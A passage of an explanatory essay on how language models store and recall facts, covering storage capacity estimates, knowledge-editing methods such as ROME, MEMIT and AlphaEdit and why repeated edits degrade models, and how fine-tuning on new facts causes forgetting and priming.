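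Where facts are stored may also depend on the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models but finds that facts in Qwen models are more concentrated in attention. Much of the standard account comes from studies of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old, so its details may not hold for current commercial models.

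### Facts in the starting vectors

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose feed-forward layer stores no facts. The researchers trained small transformers on invented facts about subjects that were each a single token. Each subject's starting vector became roughly the sum of the vectors for its attributes, such as London plus physicist plus English, and the feed-forward layer only selected the attribute that matched the relation. When the researchers gave the subjects new starting vectors for a new set of facts and left the feed-forward layer unchanged, the network answered correctly, which it could not have done if that layer had memorised the old facts.

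Real names make it harder to store facts this way, because every tower shares the same starting vector for "Tower". In the 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, the starting vectors of a subject's tokens pointed to far fewer associated words than the vectors in later layers did. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in large models the sum of attributes may form in the middle layers instead. If so, early feed-forward layers are the obvious candidate for producing it, and the two accounts may describe different stages of the same process.

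### Answers made of partial answers

The third step of recall, in which attention draws out the answer, is also less tidy than it first appeared. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in a model called Pythia-2.8b. They found that the answer was a sum of contributions from four sources:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
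- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers also raise many answers of the right type.

Most of these sources would do poorly alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". If these were the only three candidates, either type of head alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%, tied with a wrong answer. Together they would give "Italy" a score of 4 and the other two a score of 2 each, raising the probability of "Italy" to 79%.

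The output of this model's subject heads often doesn't depend on the question. For example, one head raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation heads, by contrast, raise the scores of country names even for a monument the model has little information about. The model may therefore guess a country, much as DeepSeek-V3 guessed dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

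*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the three steps as the standard picture, and the idea that several mechanisms add together as a refinement. That seems a fair summary. The steps describe the general flow of information well, but they don't specify where each fact is stored.

### How many facts fit?

Researchers can measure how much a whole model stores without knowing where each fact is. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

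Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew the details at random, so they could calculate how much information there was to learn. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits. Adding the birth city, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun brings the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight, so each person took up the equivalent of roughly 24 weights. After some fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the people, which shows they had learned more than the wording.

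At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The models they trained without feed-forward layers also stored close to 2 bits per weight. So although many models may keep most of their facts in feed-forward layers, a transformer can store facts without them.

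Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different measure and got about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings of tokens and calculated how many fewer bits it took to record the strings with the model's help than without it. Random strings contain no patterns, so all of the saving had to come from memorising. A later experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave about 0.8 bits per weight.

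| What the model had to store | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| Facts about invented people, each seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| The same kind of facts, each seen 100 times | about 1 |
| Random strings of tokens | about 3.6 |
| Random labels | about 0.8 |

These figures are compatible because a model's capacity depends on what it has to store and how it was trained. Reproducing an exact string is a different task from storing a birth date in a form that can answer a question.

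All the estimates imply that models can't keep most of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 tokens per weight. In their experiments with real text, models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace what they had memorised with more general patterns.

### Rare facts

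A fact that appears often in the training data is more likely to be stored in a model's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much information when trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the amount of useful information stored fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per useful fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000. Marking the start of useful text with a special token, as a web address might mark an encyclopedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2, evidently because the models learned to prioritize storing information from the marked text.

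These results came from small models and invented people. For leading models and fairly prominent facts, the main problem may now be recalling facts rather than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of them. Their errors were mostly failures of recall, concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reversed the order in which text usually states a fact. Letting a model reason in writing before answering improved recall.

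*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) provides further evidence that models store facts they can't reliably recall. The researchers had models answer factual questions many times, then trained them by reinforcing their right answers. Recall improved although the training introduced no new facts. The method only works if the right answer comes up at least occasionally, so it can't help with facts that a model never learned or can never produce.

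A fact that appears rarely in the training data is therefore less likely to be stored, and if it is stored, recalling it is more likely to require a prompt that resembles the text the model learned it from.

### Do grammar and facts use the same weights?

Earlier researchers had used a method to find "knowledge neurons", small groups of neurons that supposedly hold a particular fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied that method to grammar. In BERT, an older language model, the method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Both were in the same top layers where it finds neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also made words such as "several" and "both" less likely.

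The neuron didn't quite match a rule of grammar, though, because suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but usually goes with a plural one. Interfering with these neurons also overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues infer that models may handle grammar and facts by the same mechanism.

Even if facts and skills such as grammar rely on the same kind of mechanism, they could use different weights. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits for grammatical tasks with those for tasks such as naming a country's capital, and found little overlap. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues removed some components of the weights, which damaged factual recall but mostly spared logical reasoning.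 This also suggests partial separation, but arithmetic suffered along with the facts, so the division isn't simply between facts and skills.

A model can probably lose many facts and remain fluent, because much of what makes its sentences grammatical is stored separately from those facts. It is much less likely that anyone could remove one fact without affecting any others, because many neurons contribute to each answer.

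### Is it knowledge?

Niu and colleagues think "knowledge" is the wrong word for what feed-forward layers store, which they call "token expression patterns". Their main evidence comes from editing GPT-2. After they changed the model to recommend seeing a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Someone who believed that a lawyer was the right person to see for a toothache would believe the same about tooth pain.

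This shows that the edit was superficial, but not that the model had stored the original fact superficially. Before the edit, the model recommended a dentist under either description, as someone who knows what dentists do would. If models have several routes to the same answer, as Hochman and colleagues found, an edit could easily change one and miss another.

Beckmann and Queloz, by contrast, hold that a model has a basic understanding of the state of the world when it links features, for example by connecting its feature for Michael Jordan with its feature for basketball players. The enriched vector at the end of a subject's name fits this description fairly well, because it gathers many facts about the subject in one place, and the model can draw on different ones for different questions.

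In the ordinary sense, knowing something also requires that it be true, and most philosophers would add that you need good grounds for believing it. Storage in the weights guarantees neither, since a model can store a common error in the same way as a fact. "Stored information" is a safer description of what the weights contain. We can reasonably say that a model knows something, in a modest sense, if it is true and the model can recall it in different wordings and use it.

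## What happens when a fact is edited directly in the weights?

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a language model by calculating a small change to its weights, without further training. A developer might use it when a country elects a new president or a model keeps getting a date wrong. The edited model usually gives the new answer. But the same weights contribute to many other answers, so the edit can spoil some of those. After enough edits, a model may no longer write coherent text.

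### How ROME calculates an edit

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in their paper on causal tracing. It changes one weight matrix, $W$, in one feed-forward layer. The matrix turns a key $k$ (the layer's whole pattern of matches for a token) into a value $v$ (the layer's output), so $Wk = v$.

Suppose we want a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME needs three things:

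- $k_*$ is the key for the subject. Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of "Eiffel Tower", record the key at the last token each time and take the average.
- $v_*$ is an output that would make the model answer "Rome". A search algorithm adjusts the layer's output at that token until "Rome" becomes probable, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Eiffel Tower to be.
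- $C = KK^T$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. The columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia, and $C$ is large in the directions that those keys use most.

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ has to give exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. Subject to that, it should change the outputs for the ordinary keys in $K$ as little as possible. The standard method for minimising something under a constraint gives

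$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a column of numbers still to be found. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $C$ gives the edit:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

Putting this into the requirement $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The top of the fraction is the gap between the layer's current output and the output we want. The bottom is a single number that scales the update to close the gap exactly. $C^{-1}k_*$ is the subject's key after $C^{-1}$ has shrunk its components along the directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

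The formula also predicts what happens to every other key $k$. Its output moves by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*) \cdot \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. All outputs therefore move along the same line, away from "Paris" and towards "Rome" if the overlap is positive. The more a key overlaps with $k_*$, the further its output moves.

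A layer with two-number keys is enough to show this. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which leaves any key as it is, and let the first number of an output favour "Paris" and the second "Rome". For the Eiffel Tower, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and we want $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

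| Subject (invented keys) | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The Colosseum's output stays the same because its key doesn't overlap with the Eiffel Tower's. The Louvre's key does overlap, so the edit also changes the Louvre's location to Rome. In a real layer, $C$ reduces these side effects by steering the update away from commonly used directions. Some remain because a layer holds many more facts than it has dimensions, so some keys must overlap.

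### Success, rewording and locality

Meng and colleagues test edits with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. It has three main scores:

- Success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Rewording applies the same test to paraphrases of the prompt.
- Locality uses similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other buildings in Paris. It is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the old answer.

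The results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, show why all three are necessary:

| | Success | Rewording | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects, while limited fine-tuning often taught the model the new answer only for the exact wording used in training. ROME did well at both confining the edit to its subject and applying it to other wordings. After an edit that made Pierre Curie a medical researcher, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the same field as before.

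Some locality tests are less demanding. zsRE, an older set of questions, tests the model on an unrelated fact chosen from a very large range. The unedited model scored 24.2%, and the edited models all scored between 23% and 25%, including those that had done badly on neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues concede that this score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

Even a successful edit may not store the new fact the way the model stored the old one. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared among the model's leading candidates at layer 39 of 48. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit seems to have added a strong new signal in earlier layers rather than replacing the fact where the model normally recalls it.

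### Many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), stacks the keys of many new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and their target values in $V_1$, and spreads the changes over several layers. In each layer the update is, in essence,

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^T (C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

MEMIT balances two aims, getting the new outputs right and changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible, so the new outputs may not be exact. In the two-number example, if both aims had equal weight, the Eiffel Tower's output would move only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the Louvre's would move half as far as before, to (0.4, 1.0). In practice, developers give more weight to the new facts, so the edits succeed but do more damage to other outputs.

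*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEMIT can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. Both MEMIT and ROME edit a fact in one direction only. Editing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which needs a separate edit.

### One edit that ruins a model

In early 2024 researchers noticed that a single ROME edit could wreck a whole model. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average penalty $-\log p$ on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so a high value means the model predicts text badly. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) treats a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse and reports single ROME edits that caused collapse in each of the three models tested.

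Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, and its perplexity rose fiftyfold. Equally false edits, which put Sri Lanka south of Australia and made Paris the capital of Germany, caused no such rise.

A small denominator in $\Lambda$ caused the collapse. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits to GPT-2 XL but 0.04 for edits that caused collapse. Dividing by such a small number makes the update very large. If the denominator in the worked example were 0.01 instead of 1, the update would be 100 times larger and the Louvre's output would become (−79.2, 80.6). The worst edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000.

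If the code had followed the formula, this should almost never have happened. With the same key in both places, $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*$ is a kind of squared length, which is close to zero only if the key itself is. But the published program used two different keys, one averaged over texts with random words before the subject and the other taken from the subject alone. The product of two different keys can easily be close to zero even when neither key is.

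For most subjects, the two keys are so similar that this doesn't matter. Nearly all the disastrous edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt, such as "China". The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and in these models its activations are quite different from those of later tokens. In the harmless edits, "Sri Lanka" was more than one token long, and "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt. Llama 2 and Llama 3 mostly avoid this problem because they put a special token in front of every text. Yang and colleagues made them collapse by removing it. Llama 2 also collapsed on 21 CounterFact edits whose subjects ended in a full stop, which nobody has explained.

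Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, but the edits then mostly failed. In the cases that had previously caused the collapse, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer only 5% of the time, because a prompt that begins with "China" still produces the odd first-token key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompt, success rose to 100%, though only 17% of reworded prompts worked. The collapse was therefore largely a programming error and is weak evidence of how models store facts. The damage that builds up over many edits is harder to fix.

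### Decline over many edits

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) distinguishes sudden collapse from the gradual decline expected as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) documents that gradual decline in GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, locality fell steadily and the model forgot facts that earlier edits had inserted. It forgot almost three times as many of these facts with ROME as with MEMIT.

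In January 2026 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offered an explanation based on the structure of the weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T.$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, $v_i$, and produces one direction in the output, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the piece's strength. Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments on the feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B, using standard tests of language ability.

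First, they rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest pieces, which together made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 63% of its original performance. Next, they added random changes of equal size to different groups of pieces. Changes to the strongest pieces did a lot of harm, while changes to the weakest did almost none. Finally, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance held up at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the strongest directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions.

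The first two experiments make it plausible that edits ruin a model by disturbing its strongest directions. The third fits this explanation less well, because the overall similarity between the old and new strongest pieces dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing. Small rotations may have caused the early damage, but something else could have contributed.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, explain the decline differently. They measured how evenly the directions of a layer's weights are spread out, and found that editing performance dropped whenever the spread changed abruptly. Most of the six methods they tried on Llama 3 collapsed well before 3,000 edits. Their remedy weakens the part of each update that acts on the main directions of $W^TW$, which are the same as the strongest $v_i$ in Zhang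 and colleagues' account. The two teams therefore largely agree on which directions an edit should avoid, although they disagree about what to measure.

### Rings that shatter

A single edit of normal size can also spoil a model's answers about related things, so huge updates and accumulated edits don't explain all the damage. In a real model it is hard to say which answers should change after an edit, so Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2025) trained a small model on an invented world where every fact was known.

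The world contains 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each of which includes every entity in its own random order. Each fact identifies the entity one to four steps from another, clockwise or anticlockwise, in a given ring. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, but held some facts back. For instance, the model might learn that B comes after A without seeing that A comes before B.

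The trained model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen and did equally well on the reversals held back from training. It also got 79% to 94% right when it had to combine two relations in a way it hadn't seen. When the researchers plotted the activations for the entities in a ring, the points formed a ring, so the model had evidently learned the arrangement as well as the separate facts.

They then used ROME to give single facts a false answer. The distance of an edit is the number of steps between the old answer and the new one. To measure how much an edit distorted the ring, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities' activations before and after it:

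$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert}.$$

Here $D$ is the table of all those distances, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries. $R$ is zero if nothing has moved.

| Distance of the edit | Change in recall, edited ring | Change in recall, an unrelated ring | Distortion $R$, edited ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 points | −1.8 points | 1.8 |
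| 2 | −67.0 | −67.0 | 21.9 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −76.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −77.9 | 27.9 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. The damage grows with distance, mostly between one step and two. Even edits that corrected a fact the model had wrong lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among these edits, the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

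ROME's formula suggests why the distance between the old and new answers matters. The edit moves the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one by some fraction of the gap $v_* - Wk_*$. If the model places distant entities far apart, a more distant new answer widens the gap, and the outputs for the other overlapping keys move further too.

The researchers also tested larger models, including Llama 3 8B and Mamba 2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer. In both of these, the months of the year form a ring in the activations. The researchers used MEMIT to make 36 false edits, such as changing the answer to "January is followed eight months later by the month of" from "September" to "August", "July" or "June". The further the false month was from the correct one, the more distorted the ring became in both models. Llama's score on a general reasoning test also gradually fell,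 but Mamba wasn't given this test. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers edited the locations of 25 cities to put them in the wrong country. Choosing the country furthest away in the model's activations caused only about 15% more distortion than choosing the nearest.

The size of the damage in the small model is a poor guide to larger models. The small model had to fit 2,048 entities and their relations into vectors of only 24 numbers, so its facts were unusually crowded. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL typically lowers locality by a few points, compared with 70 in the small model.

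Still, the experiment shows something about how a model's knowledge is organised. Changing one entry in LOOK-UP's table of falling times would leave the others unchanged, whereas changing $g$ in EQUATION would alter every answer. A model that represents entities by their places in a shared structure is a little like EQUATION, and an edit damages related facts partly because of that structure. But the unrelated ring was damaged just as much, not through any logical connection but because those facts used some of the same weights. Widespread damage after an edit is therefore evidence of sharing, which may or may not reflect anything the model has understood.

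### Protecting selected keys

If damage comes from overlap, one remedy is to allow only updates that don't overlap with the facts we want to keep. This is the idea behind AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions at right angles to all of them, known as the null space. A matrix $P$ then removes everything else from the update, so that $PK_0 = 0$ and

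$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The outputs for the protected keys can't change, however large the update is. Another term in the calculation discourages changes to facts from earlier edits.

In the two-number example, protecting the Louvre's key, (0.8, 0.6), leaves only the direction at right angles to it, (0.6, −0.8), for the update. An update along that direction can still move the Eiffel Tower exactly to (0, 1) without moving the Louvre. But the Colosseum, which wasn't protected and which the original edit didn't affect, moves from (0, 1) to about (1.33, −0.33), so the model now places it in Paris. If we protect the Colosseum too, no direction remains and the edit becomes impossible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room, but directions that ordinary keys don't use at all are still rare, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if ordinary keys use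 it very little.

Their method did far better than the older ones after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, which they made in batches of 100 and tested on CounterFact:

| | Success | Rewording | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

A model whose probabilities were unrelated to the facts would score about 50% in every column, so the results for ROME and MEMIT suggest severe damage. AlphaEdit also kept the model's scores on six general language tests level through 3,000 edits, but locality was nearly 22 points below the unedited model's. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the protected keys, which evidently did not include all the neighbours in CounterFact. Nishi and colleagues found that AlphaEdit shattered their rings too. At distance 4, recall on the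 unrelated ring fell by 66 points with AlphaEdit, compared with 78 for ROME.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these three scores almost exactly and then kept editing. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had fallen to around 50% on success, rewording and locality. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on a test of which requests a model should refuse fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J was back to 98% success at 10,000 edits. A real recovery that large would be surprising, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it comes from an evaluation error.

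Among newer models, AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed on Gemma 2, possibly because Gemma rescales a feed-forward layer's output before passing it on, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. It also failed on Phi-3, but that result is weak evidence against AlphaEdit because the tests apparently weren't measuring Phi-3's knowledge. Even before any edits, Phi-3 scored only 45% to 54% on the three CounterFact measures and 2% to 3% on zsRE.

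More worryingly, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when they scored above 90% on success and rewording. Those scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can score well without being able to write a sensible sentence. A fault in the program that generated the text caused part of the problem. When Suresh and Hariharan worked around it, the unedited models improved but the edited ones remained incoherent. They couldn't determine whether the editing or some other fault in the code was responsible. Meng and colleagues had found a milder sign of this in 2022. Their 15 volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from fine-tuned ones, a difference that did not show up in the automatic scores.

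### Protecting the strongest directions

Zhang and colleagues based a remedy, REVIVE, on their explanation of collapse. It splits the update from any editing method into parts, each of which links one input direction $v_j$ of the original matrix to one output direction $u_i$. It then deletes every part in which either direction is among the strongest, and applies the rest. Unlike AlphaEdit, which protects a sample of keys, REVIVE protects the main structure of the matrix, whatever text uses it.

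After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, MEMIT with REVIVE still had a success score of 83% on zsRE, whereas plain MEMIT had degraded rapidly. Zhang and colleagues also report that, in tests of up to 20,000 edits, REVIVE improved the other methods they tried and preserved more of the models' general abilities. Locality fell slightly for one method, but that isn't necessarily a loss, because a method whose edits fail also leaves neighbouring facts unchanged.

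These results support the view that disturbing the strongest directions is a major reason editing ruins a model. They don't show that edits can safely change the weaker directions instead, because those directions may hold facts that general language tests rarely cover.

### Damage that locality tests miss

More generally, locality tests usually cover only facts of the same type as the edited ones, so they can't detect damage to other abilities. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that mathematical and programming abilities collapse long before general language ability does, and traces this to the choice of text for $C$.

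Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit use a sample of keys, conventionally drawn from Wikipedia, to determine which directions to protect. Wikipedia contains little code and few worked calculations, so the directions that matter for these look unused. The methods therefore let edits change those directions with little restriction, which can harm the model's coding and arithmetic.

Kwon and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2, a model whose training text is public. After 2,000 MEMIT edits with the usual Wikipedia sample, the model solved 35% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 14% of a set of programming problems. When they took the sample from OLMo-2's own pretraining text instead, it solved 49% and 24%. The edits themselves worked slightly less well, as one would expect if they were more constrained.

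Most developers don't publish their training text, and post-training changes which directions a model uses anyway. Kwon and colleagues therefore have the model generate the sample. They start each text with one random token, because otherwise a chatbot tends to produce similar helpful replies. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of the GSM8K problems with this sample and 10.9% with a sample from Wikipedia.

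The difference is large enough to cast doubt on earlier reports that edited models kept their general abilities, unless those reports tested mathematics and code. Editing still does harm with a better sample. In another experiment with OLMo-2, Kwon and colleagues combined the preserved abilities into one score between 0 and 1. With the self-written sample, that score fell from 0.91 after 1,000 edits to 0.16 after 5,000.

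## What happens to old knowledge when a model is trained on new facts?

Ordinary fine-tuning, like the more specialist technique of knowledge editing, can spoil facts that a language model already knew. Fine-tuning matters more in practice, because the example answers used in post-training often contain facts that the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made steadily more mistakes on questions it had previously answered correctly, including types of question that weren't in the training data.

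Factual forgetting is when a model wrongly answers a question it used to get right. This differs from the invented birthdays discussed earlier, where the model never knew the answers. Researchers later ran experiments to find the cause, starting with what happens when a model learns one strange text.

### Vermilion water

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a model on a text that falsely dated the appearance of mammals to 79 million years ago. Afterwards the model also produced the number 79 in sentences about how fast mammals run and how far they travel. The researchers called this priming, after the psychological term for how exposure to one thing affects a person's response to the next. Texts that contradicted common knowledge caused more priming than mundane or randomly jumbled ones, and the model retained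 them for longer. But the study used only five such false texts, too few to show what makes a text likely to prime.

A larger study, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), used 1,320 texts, nearly all of them written by Google's Gemini. Each text contains one of 12 keywords (colours, places, jobs or foods). The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to random strings of words. One is a rambling passage about hurricanes that ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

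In a separate experiment for each text, the researchers put the text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples during a model's otherwise ordinary training. They then gave the model prompts that shared the text's theme but were otherwise unrelated to it. After training on the text about joy, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion, and it described sand and human skin as vermilion too.

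They measured this with a priming score, which averages a ratio over all the test prompts $T$:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{vermilion} \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{vermilion} \mid T)}$$

As an invented example, suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.02 for polluted water and from 0.0001 to 0.01 for sand. The ratios are 200 and 100, so the score is 150. A ratio can make a trivial change look large, since a rise from one in a billion to one in a million would score 1,000. The researchers therefore also confirmed that the model wrote the keywords more often when it generated text.

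They then compared eight properties of the texts, such as length and readability, to see which predicted priming. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context before training. Texts tended to cause priming when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and caused very little otherwise. The same threshold appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce the pattern.

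The pattern also appeared among the 110 texts that shared a keyword. These texts used the same test prompts, so the keyword's starting probabilities were the same too. This suggests that the pattern is not just an artefact of rare words, such as "vermilion", starting with a low probability everywhere and so having more room to rise.

A more natural explanation is that a surprising text requires a bigger change to the weights. If so, priming should increase as the model memorises the text better. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet know the mechanism. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt, which suggests that the link depends largely on changing the weights.

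### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. The 2025 study tested this by rewriting texts so that closely related words came before the keyword. For example, one text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion, and the rewritten version first described them as a bright red-orange. The claim was the same, but "vermilion" was now much easier for the model to predict.

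The researchers tried this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower the next time. But plain rewording reduced priming less in the same comparison, so the lead-up to the keyword probably made a difference.

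They found the second remedy by accident. The usual way to simplify an update is to keep the largest changes to the weights and discard the rest. They instead discarded the largest 8% of the changes after training. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96%, while memory of the text stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

Nobody has explained why this works, and it may work only within a narrow range of percentages. Discarding 4% of the changes reduced priming only mildly. In the 2024 experiments, which used a different model and longer training, discarding the largest 20% completely erased the model's memory of the false text.

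### Eight thousand new facts

Developers usually teach a model many facts at once, along with a style of answering. To separate the effects of the two, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues first tested what a model already knew (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). They asked it each question 20 times, varying the sample questions in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always got it right and as unknown if it never did. The questions covered four relations, such as which country a place is in.

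They then fine-tuned a small Qwen 2.5 model (1.5 billion weights) on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts that were not in the training data. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on these other facts reached 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at around 96%, so the unknown facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning itself.

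Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, scored 11 to 12 points lower than versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that were known less reliably. On those that the small Qwen model had got right only some of the time, it fell from 64% to 43%.

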